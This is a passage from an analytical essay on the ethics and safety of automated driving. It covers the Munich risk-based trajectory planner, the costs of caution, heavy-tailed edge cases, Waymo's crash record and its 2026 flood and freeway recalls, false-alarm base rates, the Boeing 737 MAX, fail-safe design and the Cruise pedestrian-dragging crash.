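Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 5 m/s faster. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s. The planner estimates harm from these speed changes using American crash data, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

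The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among the acceptable paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone, which is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

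Each w is a weight that somebody must choose. The other terms are:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | The average risk to all road users |
| J_E | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, with an adjustment that reduces its influence |
| J_R | A deduction for risks to people who are themselves responsible for them |

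These aims can conflict. Suppose the fleet's designers find an intermediate lane position that injures 250 cyclists and 120 drivers. Its total of 370 is the lowest, but cyclists bear about twice the drivers' risk. The position further from the cyclist splits the risk equally but injures 30 more people. If the injuries are equally severe and nobody is to blame, only the first two terms matter. The intermediate position has an average risk of 185 per billion passes and a difference of 130 between the two groups, while the equal split has an average of 200 and no difference. With equal weights, the planner chooses the equal split. If w_E is less than about 12 percent of w_B, it chooses the intermediate position.

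The deduction for responsibility requires another judgement. It reduces the weight given to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. The planner never ignores rule-breakers completely. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and that software will often lack the information to tell them apart.

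The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers constructed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but the risk to others was greatly reduced, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

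The simulated accidents gave weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The researchers weighted the remaining principles equally for the test but said society should choose the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk.

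Later planners have changed the calculation. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modified the Munich model and also assigned each road user a risk based on ethical principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have enough information to establish that the move is safe, but the other driver doesn't.

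Their planner therefore estimates how well others can predict what the car will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, giving weight to everyone's perspective reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with a selfish planner, but increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. A purely altruistic planner did worst overall because it put its own car at much greater risk. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and again those drivers didn't react to the car, so the percentages may not hold on real roads. Choosing between the selfish, altruistic and shared perspectives is also a value judgement. At one junction, the selfish planner turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited.

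### What caution costs

The fleet's designers could avoid choosing between cyclists and drivers by making each car wait behind the cyclist until the opposite lane is clear. This applies the avoidance strategy to small risks, and it makes trips longer. Goodall reports that the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a person's travel time at $13.30.

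Suppose each wait lasts 10 seconds and also delays two cars behind, with one person in each car. A billion waits then add up to 8.3 million hours of delay, worth about $111 million, the same as preventing 12 deaths. If waiting prevents all 400 injuries in the equal-split position, waiting is clearly worthwhile if at least 12 of them would have been fatal. On a busy road where each wait lasts two minutes, the delay is worth as much as preventing about 140 deaths, and the designers might reasonably let the cars pass.

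Authorities already make such choices without doing the calculation in public. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on following distances involve an implicit trade-off between risk and traffic flow. Mobileye's safe-distance formula makes the trade-off more explicit, but somebody still has to choose the numbers that go into it. In the earlier motorway example, assuming that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² cuts the gap from 83 m to 42 m. A lane can then carry about 2,300 cars an hour instead of 1,200, but cars that can't brake that hard will be following too closely.

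Such assumptions can also affect who gets the blame. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* classifies dangerous situations as preventable or unpreventable using a simulated driver that follows Mobileye's rules. With a weaker simulated driver, more crashes would count as unpreventable.

Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a wide gap. If a car moves into the 83 m gap and leaves 40 m, the automated car must drop back 43 m. At 1 m/s slower than the traffic, that takes 43 seconds. If this happens every minute, the automated car loses only about a minute and a half per hour, but it spends most of that hour with less than its intended gap.

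A robot that accepts no risk may stand still in a dense crowd because, like Fraichard's cautious planner, it finds no safe path. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person's movements wouldn't solve it, because people in crowds make room for one another, and the robot has to take into account that they will make room for it too. Designers must then decide how much a delivery robot may rely on people to step aside, since it may never arrive if it never pushes forward, but pushing too hard makes an elderly pedestrian get out of its way.

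### Does it help to choose in advance?

Some writers think these everyday choices matter more than dilemmas. Himmelreich, in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, argues that mundane situations raise the hard questions and extreme ones are a distraction. He thinks the people of a city must agree on the answers and balance their competing interests, because the answers affect everyone there. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* also argues that the trolley problem draws attention away from subtler questions. The scale of automated driving supports this view, because a human driver decides how fast to approach a crossing each time, while developers, as Suryana and colleagues note, have to build one policy into all their vehicles.

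Supporters of the avoidance argument can reply that setting a car's lane position in an office is very different from choosing whom to hit. The designers have months to think, can consult cyclists, and can change the setting if injuries rise. Goodall adds that investigators could trace a car's risk calculations after a crash and correct them. Few human drivers could explain why they left a cyclist 1 m of space instead of 1.5 m. Choosing calmly, publicly and in advance is better than relying on habit, though it is still a judgement.

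This reply works well where designers can settle the matter with a number. Premise 1 is still false, because such choices arise on almost every trip and together affect many lives, but the car needs no judgement to keep to the lane position it has been given. The reply works less well for the double-parked van or the passer-by directing traffic, because designers can write exceptions only for the versions they foresee, and the car will meet others.

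The reply also depends on the choice being public. Paulo and Kirchmair insist in a book that the people have to decide whom cars should save, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*. Krügel and Uhl likewise prefer public debate to leaving the distribution of risk to manufacturers. Manufacturers currently have considerable freedom, since even the draft UN regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. If customers prefer cars that protect their passengers, a manufacturer has a commercial reason to set the margins in the passengers' favour. Nobody could detect this by watching one car pass one cyclist, so regulators would have to ask for the weights or wait for the injury figures.

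## Leaving the envelope: how often it happens and whether the system notices

Premise 3 of the avoidance argument is that a system will rarely leave its operating envelope and will detect when it does. How rare these departures must be depends partly on how much people use the system.

Waymo's robotaxis make more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That is about 26 million a year, so an event that happens once in a million trips would happen to the fleet about once a fortnight. Someone who makes 1,000 car trips a year would expect to encounter it once in a thousand years, so ordinary driving experience is a poor guide to what a fleet will face.

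The average also doesn't show how the events cluster. Flooded streets, for example, may cause no trouble for months, and then one storm may put a dozen cars outside their envelope in the same morning. A power cut in San Francisco had a similar effect on Waymo's cars in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### Surprises that testing doesn't find

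A company can make departures rarer by finding their causes and fixing the software. How well this works depends on how many different causes there are. Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, illustrated this with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

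| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind they met | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second case the engineers have fixed about a thousand faults, but the car is hardly any safer because 99,000 kinds of surprise remain. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Each kind of rare event adds little risk, but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the total.

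If each kind of surprise occurs once every L miles on average, the share of kinds that a car has not yet met after m miles is about e^(−m/L). That share falls to half after 0.69L miles, which is 69 million miles in the first case and 69 billion in the second. The second distance is about 255 times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

Engineers can get some idea of which case they are in by checking the test log for repeats. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is roughly the share of past events whose kind has been seen exactly once. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost every entry in the log would have a match, but if there were 100,000, about 99 percent of the entries would be unique and nearly all later surprises would also be of new kinds.

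Koopman's figures are invented, and the example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Real fixes can remove more, since a car that learns to recognise one pedestrian in a carnival costume may also recognise many others. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that engineers can use road data to anticipate whole classes of unusual situations, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat a process of driving until something fails and then fixing it.

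Attempted fixes can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that when one neural network learns the whole driving task, a mistake is harder to remove because nobody knows which training examples will correct it.

Many surprises are also new combinations of familiar things. A car may recognise pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the sign is fixed in the ground and someone is leaning on the pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Training the car on more pictures of stop signs won't necessarily enable it to distinguish these situations.

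### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's cars don't crash a lot, which suggests that they are not often outside their operating envelope in dangerous places. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
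|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal regulators require. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because human crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries, since an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two rows for underreporting, which probably makes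 human drivers look safer than they are.

Infobae reports that some critics consider the average human driver too easy a comparison, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. In response, Waymo cites an insurance study that also compared its cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to review the crash reports by hand and judge which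 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that this manual review can't be sustained as fleets grow.

This is strong evidence that avoidance works well as a policy on city streets. Waymo argues that its crash rates could be this low only if its cars can handle most of the difficult situations that people handle. That is probably right, but a crash rate doesn't measure how often cars leave the envelope or face hard decisions. A taxi that drives through a closed construction site and happens to hit nobody, or one that stops in front of a fire engine, adds miles to the record but no crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

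Some crashes involve no hard decision either. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS researchers found that the driverless car rarely hits the other vehicle. A taxi waiting at a red light, for example, has nothing to decide when another driver runs into the back of it.

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). These facts are compatible because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the construction-zone incidents that worried the DMV caused no collisions.

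### Pressure towards the boundary

A system that starts with wide margins may not keep them. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in a 1997 article, "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society". He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do things, and both tend to move the point towards accidents.

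Loosening an operating limit a little usually looks sensible to the person who does it. Suppose a robotaxi company pauses its service whenever forecasters expect more than 10 mm of rain in an hour. This happens on 20 days a year, and on 18 of them no street floods. The company can count the fares it lost on those 18 days, but not the cars it would have lost on the other two. If a manager raises the threshold to 15 mm, the company pauses on only 8 days, revenue rises, and quite possibly nothing goes wrong that year. The next manager can then cite a good record when proposing 20 mm.

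Rasmussen added that layers of protection can make this drift harder to see. If the drivers in a depot skip a brake check, nothing happens as long as the mechanics do theirs, and the mechanics may be relying on the drivers in the same way.

When a company widens its service area, it moves the boundary of its operating envelope to include conditions for which it has less evidence. Waymo began running on California freeways in November 2025 and enlarged its service areas around Sacramento, San Diego and the Bay Area in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo launched in Denver that September while still testing its vehicles in snow.

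This makes good commercial sense, because passengers want the fastest route and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are competing for them. But every extension adds kinds of surprise that earlier testing could not have found, such as a closed freeway ramp. It also adds miles, so the number of incidents can rise even as the rate per mile falls. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road.

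Supporters of avoidance can reply that monitoring and regulation push towards tighter limits. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to track "safety performance indicators" and use what they learn to improve the vehicles. A company could count, for example, how often its cars drive through standing water of any depth, and tighten its limits before a car is swept away. Regulators can also restrict where the cars drive. The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, five days after the second of the incidents that prompted it, and will lift it only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. A robotaxi company can also change the limits for its whole fleet in a day, which is much harder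 for an organisation that has to retrain thousands of people.

This is a good reply where outsiders can see what is going on. The DMV acted after a video of one of the incidents had circulated widely. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo volunteers its mileage but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

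Rasmussen doubted that ordering wider margins would be enough, because the pressures that wore away the old margin would wear away the new one. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there, which is difficult if nobody has located the boundary.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The person operating a machine usually enforces the limits of its envelope. A pilot whose aircraft can't cope with a severe storm looks at the forecast and stays on the ground. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, and so must recognise when it has passed them. They think realising that it needs to pull over is harder than doing so safely, which can itself be complicated.

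Some limits are fairly easy to check. A car with a rain sensor can detect a sudden downpour on a day when the forecast was sunny. It is harder for a system to detect conditions that its designers did not plan for and its training data did not include. A neural network converts each camera image into numbers that represent features, and it learns from training examples which features matter. If few people in those examples wore yellow, the network may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Koopman's team found this kind of fault in an early perception system, and thought that its makers had not trained it in rain or near construction sites. A network may also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic that the car can drive through.

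A separate monitor won't necessarily help. Let x be an image and φ(x) the numbers that the network computes from it. If

φ(emergency tape) = φ(loose plastic),

then any monitor that receives only these numbers must give the same answer for both. It can raise the alarm for all loose plastic or for none. To do better it needs other information, such as the original image, a different sensor or a message from the fire department. A monitor that examines the original image faces another problem, which is that almost every image is new in some way. It has to learn that an unusual cloud doesn't matter and that a strip of tape does.

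Koopman gives the example of a car trained only on dry and wet roads. A flooded or frozen road is far from its training data, so a monitor that measures this distance has a reasonable chance of detecting it. A damp road after rain lies between the two familiar conditions, and the car may treat it as completely dry. The worker holding a stop sign may not look unfamiliar at all. Designers also cannot rely on the network to signal low confidence, because learned systems tend to be over-confident in unusual situations.

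People miss things too, but they sometimes sense that something is odd before they know what it is. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. There was room to drive between them, but he slowed down because something felt wrong. Then he noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest adding a margin around the conditions engineers expect and warning the operator when a system reaches the edge of its design domain. They acknowledge that the edge may be hard to detect and that validating such domains is an open research question.

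### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if departures are rare. Suppose that a car is outside its envelope for 1 moment in 10,000. Its detector has 99 percent sensitivity, meaning that it raises the alarm in 99 percent of those moments, and it also raises the alarm in 1 percent of the moments when the car is inside. In a million moments, the results are:

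| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Inside the envelope | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 percent. If a moment lasts one second, the car has a false alarm every 100 seconds. A taxi that pulled over each time would be useless, and stopping in its lane instead would be dangerous.

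Designers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more real departures. They can also require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 moments while still catching 98 percent of departures, and about half the alarms would be right. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever confuses the detector, such as a strange shadow across the road, will probably still be there a second later.

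Another option is to respond gently. A car can reasonably slow down slightly for an alarm that is right 1 percent of the time, just as a doctor might order a cheap blood test for a rare disease. This only helps if the car acts more decisively when the evidence gets stronger.

The designers can also use information about when the car is likely to leave its envelope. During a violent storm, the car might be outside its envelope for 1 moment in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Half of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. A weather forecast can therefore help the car more than considerably better cameras would, if forecasters can predict the danger.

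### The floods of 2026

On 4 April 2026 rescuers pulled an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio, Texas, according to WDBO. On 20 April another empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in the same city. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Nobody was hurt.

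Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the software. It described the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable. So the car had detected the danger, and premise 3 held in its simplest form, but the response wasn't strong enough. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, but the base-rate problem may explain it. Most water on a road is a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk being hit from behind. Human drivers also misjudge floods, often enough that the US National Weather Service runs a campaign called "Turn Around Don't Drown".

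On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In terms of the avoidance argument, it tightened the envelope because it could not yet rely on the car's response at the boundary. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May.

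The tighter limits did not keep the cars out of water. On 20 May a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove a newspaper reporter, Rachael Knudsen, through several flooded streets and left her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Another taxi stalled with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, and said it was refining its operations in extreme weather.

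San Francisco flooded on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had been following the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., but by then some of its cars were blocking flooded streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five that could not move, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

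The following Monday, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived and after several days of talks with the city. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. People at Waymo and in the mayor's office, not the cars, made that judgement, using a forecast. They kept the whole fleet off the roads, including cars that would have spent the day on dry hilltops.

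That was probably the right decision, and it is a good example of avoidance working, but it depended on several days' warning. A burst water main can flood a street without warning, and then the car can rely only on its own sensors and software.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with construction zones. On 11 April 2026 one drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, in the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

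Waymo gave two reasons for the Bay Area events. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and cars had also given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, two individually reasonable rules conflicted, and the designers had ranked them badly for this situation. A human driver who misread the cones would have made the mistake alone, but every car in the fleet has the same ranking, so seven could make it on the same day.

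The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to reopen its freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

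The incidents are strong evidence against the generous assumption in Koopman's example that a problem is solved once it is known. They don't prove that the tail of surprises is heavy, because construction zones are common and a company could in principle learn to handle them thoroughly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In San Antonio, a car detected a boundary of its operating envelope and crossed it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a protection activated when the aircraft was far from the boundary. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people.

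The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. If the angle of attack seemed too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected this with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any one flight.

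On 29 October 2018 the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The aircraft was not close to stalling, but MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The captain countered these commands more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS used the left sensor, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

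The arithmetic of false alarms applies here too. Suppose that an airliner gets dangerously close to a stall in these conditions on 1 flight in 10 million, and that the sensor sticks at a high reading on 1 flight in a million. Then about 10 of every 11 activations will be false, however well the software works. The rarer the emergency, the more reliable the sensor has to be. It also has to be more reliable if the protection can push the aircraft towards the ground than if it only sounds a buzzer.

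Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. If each sensor fails on 1 flight in a million and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 flight in a trillion.

Failures are not always independent. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in position as it climbed away from Bilbao, Spain. Their readings agreed, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

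## Responses fixed in advance

The stall protections on the 737 MAX and the Lufthansa A321 were fixed responses, and they did harm because neither aircraft was stalling. Premise 4 of the avoidance argument instead holds that a fixed response or a human is good enough when a system really has left its envelope or is about to. For a fixed response, that depends first on whether the machine has a safe state to go to.

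### Is there a safe state?

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure sends the system to a safe state. For a train on open track, the safe state is to be stopped. Most trains use a version of the automatic brake that George Westinghouse introduced in 1872, which has a pipe of compressed air running the length of the train. The brakes stay off while the pressure holds. If a hose bursts or the train separates, the pressure drops and every carriage brakes.

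A stopped train still has to be held in place. In July 2013 a driver left an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes on and an engine running to keep up the air pressure in the brakes. Firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive shut the engine down. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. Their heat output fell to about 1 percent of full power after an hour and 0.5 percent after a day. In a reactor with a thermal output of 2,400 MW, about the size of units 2 and 3, 1 percent is 24 MW, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour. The earthquake had also cut the plant's outside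 power supply. Diesel generators took over, but about 50 minutes after the earthquake a tsunami flooded most of them, or their switchgear, and all three cores melted.

Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. As a fail-safe against leaks of radioactive steam, its valves closed automatically if the circuit that detected broken pipes lost power. When the flood cut the power, the circuit signalled the valves to close, and the government's investigators concluded that the condenser provided almost no cooling from then on.

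An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so it needs fail-operational design, meaning that its systems keep working after a failure, at least long enough to reach a safe state. Some airliners can land themselves in thick fog using several autopilot channels. If two channels disagree, the computers can't identify the faulty one, but with three, two can outvote the third and finish the landing.

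How long the system must keep working varies enormously:

| System | Safe state | What must keep working until then |
|---|---|---|
| Train on open track | Stopped, with the brakes on | The brakes, for a minute or so |
| Car on a motorway | Parked off the road | Steering, brakes and sensors, for perhaps half a minute |
| Twin-engine airliner over an ocean | On the ground | One engine and the flight controls, often for up to three hours |
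| Reactor after shutdown | Fuel cool enough for air alone to carry the heat away | Cooling, for years |

Backups help only if the same event doesn't disable them all. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the nuclear industry could not make vital systems extremely reliable just by adding copies. It also needed different designs, such as different kinds of diesel generator. Fukushima supports this. The one generator that kept supplying power was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building. It served units 5 and 6, whose fuel survived.

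### Where should a car stop?

The safe state that designers intend for an automated car is the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition. When a trip can't continue, a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss". SAE's definition mentions only the risk of a crash. The difference matters when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine because, as Koopman and Widen observe, the car has lowered its own risk of crashing but may have raised the risk to anyone waiting for the fire crew.

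The car reaches this condition by a minimal risk manoeuvre. The standard ISO 23793-1, as iTeh Standards summarises it, distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and calls the straight stop and the in-lane stop the simplest types. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers parking outside the traffic lanes, but accepts a stop in the car's path if an axle breaks, the road ahead floods or heavy traffic blocks the way to the kerb. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once, the car should stop where it is, because continuing without seeing would be worse. The consortium calls this stop a failure mitigation strategy rather than a minimal risk condition, because the automated system can no longer achieve one.

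"Minimal" means only the lowest risk available at that moment. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons for a car to begin the manoeuvre, from flash ice to a passenger grabbing the controls, and stress that the car may end up somewhere unacceptable. One example is a stop in a motorway lane.

One proposal, published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), therefore ranks stopping places from a live lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a car needs several such conditions because its equipment can degrade in many ways. A car can probably still reach a car park after losing one camera, but not after breaking an axle.

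The Stanford proposal also separates the condition a car can attain from the condition people should expect of it. If a deer destroys a car's sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, since the shoulder is free and the car can still move, so the automated system has failed. If the driveshaft had broken instead, no driving system could have reached the shoulder, and stopping in the lane would count as a success. Without this distinction, a badly designed car that can only stop in its lane would achieve its minimal risk condition every time.

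A ranking of places doesn't settle which one to aim for, because getting to a better place has risks too. Take a damaged car in a motorway lane, with these invented figures:

- While it stands in the lane, the chance that another vehicle hits it is 0.2 percent a minute.
- Limping to the shoulder has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a crash.
- On the shoulder, the danger is negligible.

If help takes 20 minutes, staying put carries a risk of about 4 percent, so the car should limp. If the police can close the lane within 2 minutes, staying carries a risk of 0.4 percent and is slightly better than limping. If the steering is so badly damaged that limping has a 5 percent chance of causing a crash, the car should stay even if help takes 20 minutes. A fixed rule can include this comparison, but only if the software can estimate the damage and the waiting time.

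### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over out of traffic. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching more than 7 mph (11 km/h), before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

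Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor scrape, since a stationary car in a lane can cause another crash. It was the wrong response here, and the software selected it because it had misclassified the collision and lost track of the woman. Koopman and Widen say the taxi could arguably have avoided hitting her by driving more defensively. They find the second movement harder to excuse, because the car had just hit someone and moved off without first locating her. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known a collision had occurred and would not have driven on without looking into it.

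This case supports an objection to premise 4. The car was no longer in a situation it could handle, its fixed response made the injuries worse, and an ordinary person at the scene would very probably have done better.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have now driven. A small fleet's testing could therefore miss a fault that would matter in a large fleet.

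The remedy was another fixed response. It suits most collisions with pedestrians, but would be a bad one if the car had stopped on a level crossing. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre chosen without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre.

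### What the rules require

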